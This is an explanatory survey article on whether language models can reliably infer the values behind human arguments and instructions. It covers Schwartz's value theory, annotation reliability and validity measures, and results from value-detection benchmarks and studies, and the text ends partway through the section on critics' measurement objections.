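# Can language models reliably infer the values behind human arguments and instructions?

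## Human values and what it means to infer them from text

Inferring values from text means working out which broad goals lie behind something a person has written. An argument for longer prison sentences may rest on a concern for public safety or on respect for rules, even if its author mentions neither. Psychologists and political scientists used to do this work by hand or with word lists. In value detection, a program labels texts with the values they express or appeal to. The program is now often a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Whether its labels are trustworthy depends on what a value is, what a label stands for, and how the labels can be checked.

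### Schwartz's theory of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the theory on which much of value detection relies. His paper *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) lists five features of values on which researchers broadly agree. A value is a belief that concerns desirable end states or ways of behaving, transcends particular situations, guides how people choose and judge, and is ranked by importance relative to other values. Security and independence have all five features, unlike thirst or a preference for blue ties.

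The third feature, abstractness, and the fifth, order of importance, cause most of the difficulty in inferring values from writing. *Basic Human Values* (Schwartz) distinguishes values from attitudes and norms, which usually concern specific actions or objects. Someone who petitions for a lower speed limit on their own street is expressing an attitude. A concern for safety, which is a value, may explain it, but the reader of the petition sees only the attitude. Nearly everyone cares about safety to some degree, so it is more informative to know what a person would give up for it. A value inventory, a questionnaire that measures how important each value is to someone, addresses this by asking each respondent about every value. In Schwartz's original inventory, people picked out the most and least important of 56 items, then rated them all from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance).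 Ordinary prose rarely compares so many values.

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements that every society must meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival of groups. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues divided the ten into 19 narrower values, called the refined values.

| Larger group | Basic value | Central goal | Refined values |
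|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Shared between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face |
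| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
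| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The rows form a circle, so universalism at the bottom is next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values share a motive. Power and achievement both involve social esteem, for example, and self-direction and universalism both involve relying on one's own judgment. Values on opposite sides conflict because acting on one tends to get in the way of the other. A person bent on personal success has less time for people who need help, and a person who keeps to inherited customs has less room for novelty. Two oppositions summarise the circle, openness to change versus conservation and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence.

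The borders between neighbouring values are a matter of convenience. Schwartz held from the start that the circle is a continuum, and later writers compared it to the continuum of colours. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, applied that idea by dividing the circle more finely, then tested a new inventory on 6,059 people in ten countries. They had practical reasons for the finer division. For example, the single label "security" hides a difference found in Italy, Spain and Germany, where concern for the security of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own security did not predict it at all.

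Two of the refined values, face and humility, did not come from splitting an old one. Face, the wish to protect one's public image, lies between power and security. Humility emerged from questionnaire items that had been measuring tradition, although the definition of tradition doesn't mention it. Researchers who convert the 19 labels back into ten therefore have to decide where humility goes, and they don't all follow the table. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) put it under conformity in *ValuesML*, a collection of news articles and party manifestos that experts labelled for values. Two sets of labels can thus differ at the level of the ten basic values even when the annotators (the people who label the texts) interpret every sentence the same way.

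### Appeals, perceptions and held values

"The values in a text" can mean the values an argument appeals to, the values a reader perceives in it, or the values its author holds. Researchers use similar words for all three, and often the same list of labels.

An argument appeals to a value when it needs that value to persuade. In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who insists that anyone who commits a crime should face prosecution, however forced they felt. The speaker names no value, but the argument persuades through its connection to values such as a safe country or proper behaviour. To find such connections, the team told annotators to imagine a person making the argument and then being asked "Why is that good?" For each of 54 values, the annotators judged whether the person might reply with that value, for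 example "because it is good to be polite". Since they judged only what the person might say, the test identifies plausible justifications for the argument, and the speaker's actual reason could be different.

Research on how values are perceived focuses on the person reading an argument rather than on the argument itself. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked American participants to rate how strongly posts from the social network X expressed Schwartz's values. One post made the point that not every disability is visible. All its raters agreed that it strongly expressed concern for equality and justice and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from looking at people, while others saw little or no humility in it. Epstein and colleagues consider both responses valid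 because readers differ in how they understand both humility and the post.

Both kinds of inference concern expressed values, the values that readers find in a text, but they differ in what would make a label wrong. A careless reader can miss what an argument appeals to and a careful one can correct the mistake, whereas a reader's own answer largely settles what that reader perceives. *ValuesML* is closer to the first kind, because its annotators learned to prioritize the value a passage most directly expresses, and expert curators settled disagreements. The labels also record whether a passage presents a value as attained or as constrained. The same policy may appear in one article as a gain for freedom and in another as a threat to safety, and a label without this mark would not show which way the writer leans.

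A held value is one that the author actually has, and value inventories are designed to measure these. Many earlier studies of social media treated posts as stable signs of their authors' dispositions. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) point to research on the limits of that approach, including conversational norms that restrict which values people express. They gathered about 7.5 million public posts from the Russian network VKontakte after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while censorship and self-censorship were growing, so a user who never mentions a value may still hold it. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) addresses another difficulty, which is that a single news report can contain the words of several people. A label is of little use unless the reader knows whose value it is.

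### One short argument

Kiesel and colleagues analyze the argument that social media is good for us because it makes life much easier, even though it might make people less polite. On their analysis, the argument appeals to a comfortable life as something desirable in general, and anyone who accepts it has to rank a comfortable life above politeness. They classify a comfortable life under personal security and politeness under interpersonal conformity in their list of values.

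A reader could reasonably reach a different answer. Schwartz and colleagues define personal security as safety in one's immediate environment, and it is not obvious that an easier life is safer. Kiesel and colleagues took "have a comfortable life" from other lists of values and placed it under personal security in Schwartz's scheme. Someone working from Schwartz's definitions alone might choose hedonism, or decide that no value on the list quite fits. Politeness is also hard to label. One annotator will leave it out because the author is willing to sacrifice it, and another will mark it because the author concedes that losing it is a drawback. Under the rules of *ValuesML*, an annotator could record it as a constrained value, which preserves more of the author's meaning.

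None of this establishes what the author cares about. The author might be a student who was assigned that side in a debate, or a very courteous person who thinks convenience matters more than courtesy in this one case. Of the 5,270 arguments that Kiesel and colleagues labelled, 5,020 came from a collection in which crowdworkers wrote one argument for and one against the same proposition. When one person has written both sides, the values in either argument are weak evidence of what that person values.

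Inferring an author's values doesn't establish what the author wants done. Suppose the same author asks an assistant to write to a colleague who has missed a deadline. An assistant that had concluded "prefers comfort to politeness" might send something curt. But the author accepted a less polite society in exchange for a useful technology, and expressed no wish to be rude to anyone. Even a correct label leaves the author's wishes unclear, because a value is an abstract goal that many actions can serve. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite research in which people in Brazil associated protecting the environment with saving water, while people in the United Kingdom associated it with recycling.

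The gap matters for any AI system that acts on someone's behalf. Its overseer, the person who directs or supervises it and whose wishes it should serve, cannot foresee every case, so the system must sometimes decide what an instruction implies for a case it doesn't cover. Suppose an overseer writes, "Keep the old booking system running until March," and a supplier then offers a better system in January. If the overseer wanted stability, the AI should decline the offer. If the overseer wanted to honour a contract, the AI should read the contract, and if the overseer wanted to spare colleagues a change in their busiest month, the AI should ask them. The instruction fits all three motives, and it is typical of what people write to AI systems. *Values in the Wild* (2025) used a language model to list the values that users express in conversations, and told the model not to count mere requests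 for technical help or facts, or text that users had pasted in for editing. This was a sensible precaution against reading too much into what users wrote, but it would leave many instructions with no value label.

### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability and construct validity are two basic criteria psychologists use to judge any measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements give the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Suppose a bathroom scale is used to test physical fitness. If a person steps on it three times in a minute and sees the same number each time, the scale is reliable. It is still a poor measure of fitness, since a rower and an office worker who never exercises can weigh the same. Reliability is necessary, because a scale with erratic readings would be useless for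 measuring anything, but it is easier to demonstrate than construct validity.

A claim of validity has to name the thing measured. A scale, for example, is valid for weight. *Position* (2025), which treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement, separates a concept from the instruments that researchers use to measure it. These instruments include annotation guidelines, classifiers, and the rules for combining several people's judgments. The same value labels could be a valid measure of the values an argument appeals to but a poor measure of the values its author holds.

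Nobody can observe a value directly, so the evidence for validity has to be indirect. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following the researchers Jacobs and Wallach, describes several kinds. Scores should correlate with other measures of the same thing, so labels meant to show held values should agree with what the same people report on an inventory. Scores should not track something else, as they would if a program marked "tradition" whenever a text mentioned religion. They should also predict related facts, such as what people later choose. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes validity as a cumulative argument from converging evidence, which seems right because no single check would be enough. Comparisons between groups also require measurement invariance, which means that the measure works the same way in each group.

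### Krippendorff's alpha

For reliability among annotators, the usual statistic is Krippendorff's alpha. Plain percentage agreement misleads, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the amount that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each make ten yes-or-no judgments. If the question is whether each of ten arguments appeals to tradition, Meg answers yes twice and Owen four times, and only one argument gets a yes from both. They agree on six of the ten, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Expected disagreement is the chance that two answers differ when drawn at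 random, without replacement, from all 20 answers (6 yes and 14 no). That is 2 × (6/20) × (14/19), or about 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, so Meg and Owen's 60 per cent agreement is barely better than chance.

The correction matters most for rare labels. Artstein describes a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 are of interest. Two annotators who marked completely different sets of 200 would still agree that 98 per cent of the text contains nothing to mark. Many values are similarly rare. For example, "be humble" applies to 1.4 per cent of arguments in the American part of the data from Kiesel and colleagues. Scharfbillig and colleagues mention 0.667 as a commonly cited threshold for an acceptable alpha.

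### F1 and its limits

When researchers test a model, they usually compare its output with a consensus label, one label per text that they make by combining several annotators' judgments. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the consensus, and recall is the share of the consensus labels that the model finds. Suppose the consensus has tradition in 8 of 100 posts, and a model marks 10 posts, 6 of them correctly. Precision is 6/10, or 0.60, and recall is 6/8, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

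F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. A model that marked all 100 posts would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.08, giving an F1 of about 0.15. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the values, so a rare value such as humility counts as much as a common one.

Unlike alpha, F1 has no built-in correction for chance, so a score means little without a baseline. Kiesel and colleagues included a baseline that assigns every label to every argument. Its macro F1 was 0.16 on the 54 specific values. On the coarse distinction between values with a personal focus and values with a social focus, it scored 0.92 because most arguments had both labels. A trained model also scored 0.92 there.

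F1 also treats the consensus label as correct, and a model can be extremely consistent without matching it. Milkova and Rudnev had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, judge three times whether posts expressed any value. The three runs had a Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.95, compared with 0.53 for three human experts. But the model's F1 against the experts' majority view was 0.65, no better than that of crowdworkers, whose kappa was only 0.44. The model repeated the same errors across runs, often finding values in advertising and stock inspirational phrases.

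People can share an error as well. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) compared how authors and readers of social media posts described the event behind each post. Readers' descriptions resembled one another more than they resembled the author's, partly because authors knew things they had left out of the post. The study covered events rather than values, but the same pattern could easily arise with values, and a high alpha among readers would not reveal it.

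### The main views

Some researchers think that models already identify expressed values about as well as people do, and well enough to be useful, at least across large collections of text. Critics who draw on measurement theory reply that agreement with annotators does not establish validity, and they want value labels to pass the kinds of tests that psychologists apply to questionnaires. Perspectivists, including Epstein and colleagues, deny that every text has one right label and prefer to predict how a particular reader will interpret it. Others are concerned mainly with how AI systems should act, and argue that a system unsure of what its overseer wants should ask, and should treat any value it has inferred as a guess.

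## The case that models read values well enough to use

People give reasons when they want to persuade others, and repeatedly asking why those reasons matter soon leads to goals such as safety, fairness or freedom. Most readers can work out these goals without training in psychology. Language models have learned from vast amounts of such reasoning, so optimists expect them to infer the goals too. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption that social scientists have defined values precisely enough for language models to label them as accurately as experts can.

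Models are appealing largely because they are cheap. On average, the crowdworkers who labelled arguments for Kiesel and colleagues took 2 minutes and 40 seconds per argument and earned $8.12 an hour, so labels from three people cost a little over a dollar per argument. Researchers often want to label far more text than they can afford at that price. Epstein and colleagues mention a project that built value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. Human labels would have cost about $12 million at the same rate, and a model can do the work for a small fraction of that. Models can also be very consistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, gave nearly identical results in its three runs on Russian posts.

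Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) also argue in *EAVIT* that people may not answer questionnaires about their values honestly. A selfish person is unlikely to answer "no" when asked whether they care about others, but their posts may reveal their selfishness. If models could recover values from text that people wrote for other purposes, researchers would have a measure that is inexpensive to collect and hard to fake. These benefits depend on the models' accuracy, which researchers can assess only with texts that people have already labelled.

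### How Kiesel and colleagues set the task

In 2022, Kiesel and colleagues built the first large collection of arguments with value labels. For their list of values, they started from Schwartz's refined values, compared these with three other lists using a sample of arguments, and added what seemed to be missing. The resulting list has 54 specific values, each phrased to complete "It is good to ...", such as "be creative" or "have privacy". These fall into 20 categories, which are Schwartz's 19 refined values plus objectivity, a new category for arguments that appeal to logic or an impartial view.

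Every argument in the collection has a conclusion, a premise, and a mark for whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. For each value, annotators decided whether the person making the argument might give that value in reply to "Why is that good?" They were instructed that one to five values were typical and that more than ten would be too many. Three annotators judged each of the 5,270 arguments, producing about 850,000 yes-or-no answers. A statistical program that estimates each annotator's reliability then merged the three sets of answers into a consensus label.

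Annotators spent 160 seconds on each argument and judged it against 54 values, which left about three seconds per answer, including reading time. The consensus labels therefore record quick impressions. Agreement was moderate, with an alpha of 0.49, and Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling so many values at once. When a model's answer differs from one of these labels, the error is sometimes in the label.

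### Word lists and encoder models

The oldest automatic method uses a list of words that signal each value, such as "safe" and "protect" for security, and counts how often they occur in a text. Ponizovskiy and colleagues published such a list for Schwartz's values in 2020, drawing on Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters. Anyone can inspect a word list and see why a text got its score. But the method misses values that a writer implies but doesn't state. One argument in the 2022 collection supports austerity because it will help reduce the country's deficit. Its consensus labels are "having no debts", "having a stable society" and "being responsible", but the words "debts", "stable" and "responsible" don't appear in the argument.

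An encoder model can learn such connections from examples. BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, is the best known. It converts a text into a list of numbers that reflect its wording and context, and an added final layer turns those numbers into one score per value. During fine-tuning, a training program compares the scores with the consensus labels for thousands of arguments and adjusts the model to reduce the errors. If arguments about deficits often carry the label for responsibility, the model learns to predict that label for new arguments about deficits. The researcher then picks a threshold, and the model assigns every value that scores above it.

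Kiesel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on arguments about 60 topics and tested it on arguments about seven others. Its macro F1 was 0.25 on the 54 values and 0.34 on the 20 categories. It did much better on a few values, reaching 0.81 for "having good health". But its average precision on the 54 values was 0.40, which they considered clearly too low for practical use.

A year later the group held an open contest, ValueEval'23. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 4*, report that 39 teams took part, using an enlarged collection of 9,324 arguments. The new sources included a public consultation on the future of Europe, a classical Islamic text and articles from The New York Times. Systems had to decide which of the 20 categories each argument appealed to. Nearly all the teams fine-tuned models from the same broad family as BERT.

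The winning team, code-named "Adam Smith", averaged the scores of 12 encoder models and reached a macro F1 of 0.56 on the main test set, compared with 0.42 for BERT and 0.26 for a baseline that assigns every value to every argument. (The organisers calculated macro F1 from average precision and average recall, rather than by averaging F1 scores.) Another leading team raised its score from 0.53 to 0.55 by adding 100 arguments to its training data, so a shortage of examples probably limited the systems.

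The average covers large differences between values. The best F1 for nature was 0.87, while no system scored above 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, face or humility. Kiesel and colleagues had noticed in 2022 that BERT did worse on rare values, and suggested that these values had too few training examples or a less developed vocabulary. Rarity alone can't explain the differences, because "have harmony with nature" and "have life accepted as is", the main value under humility, each apply to just under 6 per cent of the enlarged collection. An argument about nature usually mentions animals, pollution or the climate, whereas an argument for accepting life as it is could be about almost anything, so its wording gives a model far fewer clues.

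BERT did considerably worse on the new category, objectivity, than a baseline that assigns the category to every argument. Schwartz and colleagues had left truth-seeking out of their theory because it correlated with values all around the circle, and Kiesel and colleagues suspect that this is connected to BERT's poor scores. If so, the scores reflect a badly defined category as well as weak models, and better models would not fully solve the problem.

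### Prompted models and a hybrid

A researcher can use a large language model zero-shot, without training examples, by giving it a definition of a value and a text and asking whether the text appeals to that value. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, tried this with Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. They asked about each value category separately and took the majority answer from five runs. The model had a macro F1 of 0.19 on the ValueEval'23 test set, below the 0.26 of a baseline that assigns every category to every argument.

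The reason is low precision. Llama-2-7B was right in 16 per cent of the cases where it answered "yes", and a category applies to 15 per cent of the test arguments on average, so its "yes" carried almost no information. After fine-tuning on the contest's training data, the same model scored 0.53, close to the winning ensemble of 12. Sceptics could argue that the model had only learned the habits of a particular group of annotators, including how freely they assign labels. An optimist would reply that a small model from 2023 was bound to need fine-tuning, and that larger ones should need less.

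Later results support the optimistic view on this point. Zhu and colleagues gave the task to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, without fine-tuning it. With the definitions of all 20 categories in one prompt, the model scored 0.52. Asking about one category at a time raised the score only to 0.54, and having the model write out its reasoning before each answer raised it to 0.58. An off-the-shelf model could thus match a system that a specialist team had trained for the task a year or two earlier.

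Zhu and colleagues also describe two weaknesses of prompting. When the prompt contains a long list of definitions, the model tends to pick values from the beginning and end of the list. When the prompt contains one value at a time, the model answers "yes" too often. They report that it does so in more than 60 per cent of cases, or 40 per cent when it reasons first. These percentages are hard to reconcile with their reported accuracy of 85 to 89 per cent. Only about 15 per cent of the possible labels are correct, so a model that answered "yes" 60 per cent of the time could be right in at most 55 per cent of its decisions. The tendency to answer "yes" is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

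Their own system, EAVIT, combines a fine-tuned model with a prompted one:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, writes a short explanation for each label in the training data. It also writes about 8,000 new examples, many of them for rare values.
2. The researchers fine-tune Llama-2-13B, a model small enough to run on their own computers, to produce both labels and explanations.
3. For each new text, this model draws up a list of values five times. With the settings that Zhu and colleagues chose, a value on all five lists counts as present and a value on none of them counts as absent.
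4. GPT-4o decides on the remaining values, 3.3 per text on average. Its prompt contains the definitions of those values only.

Dividing the work between the two models makes sense because they have different strengths. The small model has learned the annotators' conventions, and although its answers are inconsistent, the inconsistencies show which cases are hard. GPT-4o is better at understanding the text and does best with a short prompt. EAVIT scored 0.69 on the ValueEval'23 test set, compared with 0.57 for the fine-tuned Llama model without GPT-4o. EAVIT used about 450 GPT-4o tokens (words or parts of words) per text, while prompting alone used 2,400 to 3,600.

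| System | How it works | Macro F1 on 20 categories | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Gives every label to every argument | 0.26 | Kiesel and colleagues |
| BERT | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.42 | Kiesel and colleagues |
| "Adam Smith" | Twelve fine-tuned encoders | 0.56 | Kiesel and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | Prompted, zero-shot | 0.19 | Mirzakhmedova and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuned | 0.53 | Mirzakhmedova and colleagues |
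| GPT-4o | Prompted, all categories at once | 0.52 | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Prompted, one category at a time, with reasoning | 0.58 | Zhu and colleagues |
| EAVIT with GPT-4o | Fine-tuned model, then prompted model | 0.69 | Zhu and colleagues |

Scores are clearly rising, and developers have replaced GPT-4o several times since. It is less clear how much higher they could go. To score perfectly, a model would have to reproduce every mistake in labels that crowdworkers produced at three seconds a judgment, and an F1 of 0.69 is hard to interpret without knowing what a fourth crowdworker would have scored. The dataset has also been public since 2023, so newer models' training data may include parts of it.

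Zhu and colleagues tried to infer a person's overall values, rather than the values in a single text. They took 20 real people's answers to ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and had GPT-4 play each person and give opinions on 20 social topics. EAVIT's labels for these opinions matched the survey answers with a mean accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o with a single prompt. The researchers see this as an early step toward an alternative to questionnaires. But GPT-4, unlike a real person, had the survey answers in front of it as it wrote, so the experiment shows only that models can recover values that another model was told to express.

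### Comparisons with groups of readers

Social media posts allow a more direct comparison between models and people, because Epstein and colleagues had several people rate each post. The raters scored how strongly a post expressed each of the 19 refined values, on a scale from 0 to 6. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested GPT-4o on about 4,500 of these posts, each with at least four raters. They gave the model definitions of all 19 values, two posts they had scored by hand, and the post to be rated, with any images or links.

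GPT-4o's scores were closer to the average rating for each post than individual people's scores were, on average, to the average of the other raters. Its root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for the average person. The plain average error was 0.95 for GPT-4o and 1.07 for people. By that second measure, people did slightly better than the model on three values (stimulation, achievement and personal security).

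This is probably the optimists' best-known kind of evidence, but comparing errors in this way favours whoever avoids extreme answers, and it always makes people who disagree with one another look bad. Suppose five people rate how much humility a post expresses, and their scores are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 6. The average is 2. Each person's distance from the average of the other four is 2.5, or 5 for the one who said 6, so the average human error is 3. A program that gave every post a 2 for humility would have no error on this post, although it had learned nothing about humility.

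Epstein and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing rankings. For each post, they measured how similarly two sets of ratings ordered the 19 values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation between two people was 0.201. Zero-shot GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.165, so by this measure it did worse than a randomly chosen person. The two teams' prompts also differed, which may account for part of the contrast.

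Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts on which raters had largely agreed. On posts it had not seen, its correlation with individual people rose to 0.294, about as high as the correlation between individuals and the average rating of eight or more other people. All these correlations are low in absolute terms, partly because most ratings are 0 and a single changed score can reshuffle the ranking. Still, a researcher could reasonably use the fine-tuned model in place of a small panel to estimate how American readers would rate a post. The evidence for using GPT-4o without fine-tuning is weaker.

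*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (July 2026) reports stronger results on a simpler task. Two language models had assigned one of Schwartz's ten basic values to each of 1,000 short Russian texts. Twelve people then labelled the texts, two people per text, without seeing the models' choices. An individual's label matched the models' label 78.1 per cent of the time, while the two people who read the same text matched each other 62.4 per cent of the time. Both people chose the models' label for 611 texts and agreed on a different label for only about 13.

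The task was easier than most real ones. Annotators had to choose exactly one value for each text, even if they thought it expressed none or several. The set also included only texts that the two models had labeled the same way. Within those limits, the models' labels represented the annotators' shared judgment better than a single annotator's label would have.

### Putting the labels to use

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether the labels are good enough to re-order a social media feed. Each user gives every value a weight between −1 (show me less of this) and 1 (show me more). A program multiplies each weight by GPT-4o's score for that value in a post and adds up the results. If a user gives tradition a weight of 1, personal security 0.25 and every other value 0, a post that scores 3 on tradition and 4 on personal security gets (1 × 3) + (0.25 × 4) = 4. Posts with the highest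 totals go to the top.

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a value inventory, and the researchers re-ranked posts from each user's own feed by one of that person's most important values. Each user then saw the new feed beside X's usual one, without labels, and had to pick the one with more content reflecting that value. Participants were right in 76.1 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They always recognised feeds ranked by the value of nature, but did no better than chance with interpersonal conformity (47.1 per cent). In a second experiment, users weighted the values themselves with sliders, and those who could adjust all 19 values recognised their own feed 61.0 per cent of the time.

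This kind of test is useful because it doesn't rely on a consensus label. People who had never seen GPT-4o's scores noticed their effect. But they may sometimes have noticed the topic rather than the values. A feed ranked by nature fills up with posts about nature, which a person can spot without thinking about values. In a smaller study, where 13 people talked through their choices aloud, one participant raised the achievement slider to see more posts about AI.

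Ranking can also work despite some scoring errors. GPT-4o found at least some trace of a value in 94.4 per cent of the 212,663 posts collected in the second experiment. If that is too many, the order of the feed may hardly change, because scoring every post too high by the same small amount doesn't affect the order. The same error would matter much more to someone counting how many posts express a value.

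### Values in real conversations

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied value detection to the instructions people give an AI system. *Values in the Wild* started with 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers required interpretation rather than just facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that appeared in each conversation, describing each value in a few words of its own instead of choosing from a fixed list. The study focused mainly on Claude's values, but the researchers extracted users' values as well.

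To protect privacy, the researchers told the model to list only values that a user had stated, and not to guess at values from the user's choices. In their example, a user is deciding between a nice resort and a modest campground for a family reunion, and says that the reunion should strengthen family bonds. The model should list "family bonds", but it should not conclude that the user cares about including poorer relatives, even though the user has mentioned the difference in cost.

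Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8 per cent of the time. That is far above any score from ValueEval'23, but ValueEval'23 was a much harder test. The reviewers' figure covers only the values that the model listed, so it is closer to precision than to F1. Accepting a reasonable label that has been proposed is also easier than coming up with the same one independently. The instructions also excluded the hardest cases by asking the model to report only values that users had put into words. It found no user values in 54.9 per cent of the conversations.

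The most common user values were authenticity (in 3.8 per cent of conversations), efficiency (2.6 per cent) and clarity (2.2 per cent). Conversations labelled "authenticity" were most often about writing marketing material, fiction, or documents such as job applications. A user who asks for an authentic cover letter is describing the letter they want, so a reviewer could correctly approve the label even though a reader might learn nothing from it about the user's values in Schwartz's sense. The Anthropic team defined a value more loosely, as a consideration that guides a response, which seems reasonable for describing conversations.

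### Agreement and measurement

In nearly all this evidence, a model produced labels and people produced or approved similar ones. The main objection is that such agreement doesn't show that the labels measure values. If annotators respond to the topic of an argument, or to the first plausible word on a list of 54, a model that copies them perfectly will do the same. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it trains a model to reproduce the annotators' mistakes along with their insights. Raising the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.69 brings the model closer to the annotators' consensus but doesn't show what that consensus measures.

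Optimists can reply that readers' judgment is the right standard for expressed values. An argument appeals to fairness if competent readers would take fairness to be its point, and there is no further fact for an instrument to measure. Someone who studies how newspapers justify a policy wants to know how readers would understand the articles. A model that predicts this at least as well as another reader does is a good substitute for a reader, particularly over thousands of articles, where unbiased errors largely cancel out. The feed experiments, despite their limits, also show that the labels make a difference people can see.

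The reply is persuasive for expressed values, as long as the annotators are competent readers who had time to think. It gives much less support to Zhu and colleagues' hope of replacing questionnaires, because readers have no special authority on what an author privately cares about. The Anthropic team concedes this when it writes that it is "impossible to fully determine underlying values from conversational data alone". Jahanbakhsh and colleagues were similarly cautious in designing their feed system. They let GPT-4o decide which values a post expresses, but asked users what they cared about, using an inventory or the sliders.

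## The case that value labels fail as measurements

Critics of value detection point out that naming a program's score "security" doesn't make it a measure of security. They want evidence that the score behaves as such a measure should. Agreement with human labels is weak evidence, because those labels need the same kind of support.

Psychologists developed the argument in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability. Schwartz's value inventories were later held to the same standards, with mixed results, but most value detectors have hardly been tested against them.

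### When the standard is no better than the test

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots in a certain drawing test have a trait called compulsive rigidity. The psychologist can compare the test results with psychiatrists' ratings of the same patients' rigidity. But one psychiatrist rated an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which is no better evidence of rigidity than counting dots. If the test and the ratings agree, both probably reflect some common factor, but there is no reason to treat the ratings as the standard for judging the test. Compulsive rigidity is supposed to be a trait of the patient, and a psychiatrist's impression is only one sign of it.

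If "tradition" is supposed to mean more than the impression a text makes on annotators, then annotators can be wrong about it, just as a psychiatrist can misdiagnose a patient. F1 scores a model against the annotators' labels, so a researcher who relies on it treats those labels as if they couldn't be wrong.

Agreement with human judgment is still useful when a measure is new. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched their sense of hot and cold. Thermometers then proved more consistent than the senses, and physicists developed a theory that explained why mercury expands. Cronbach and Meehl tell a similar story about intelligence tests, which psychologists first valued because the scores tended to match teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and look for something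 that had misled the teachers. In both cases, other evidence had accumulated before people trusted the measure over human judgment. Most value detectors still have little evidence behind them beyond agreement with human judgment.

The other evidence comes from a pattern of results. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but have almost no relation to social class or career plans, anxiety is the better explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call such a web of expected relations a nomological network, which Trochim translates as "lawful network" in *The Nomological Network*.

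When a model predicts a value label correctly, the rival explanation is usually that it detected the argument's topic, such as religion in the case of tradition. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need arguments that mention churches without appealing to tradition, and others that appeal to tradition while discussing an unrelated topic such as software. An ordinary test set contains few of either because it is drawn from the same source as the training data.

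### Several traits, several methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned these ideas into a procedure. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and put the correlations in one table. Convergent validity requires different methods of measuring the same trait to agree. Discriminant validity requires measures of different traits to agree less, even when they share a method, so a test can fail because it correlates too strongly with a measure of another trait.

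A measure can be reliable and still fail to measure what it is meant to. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy and honesty, and both sets of ratings were reliable (0.82 for courtesy and 0.80 for honesty). But the courtesy ratings correlated at 0.74 with the honesty ratings and at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Presumably the children had a general opinion of each classmate and applied it to every question.

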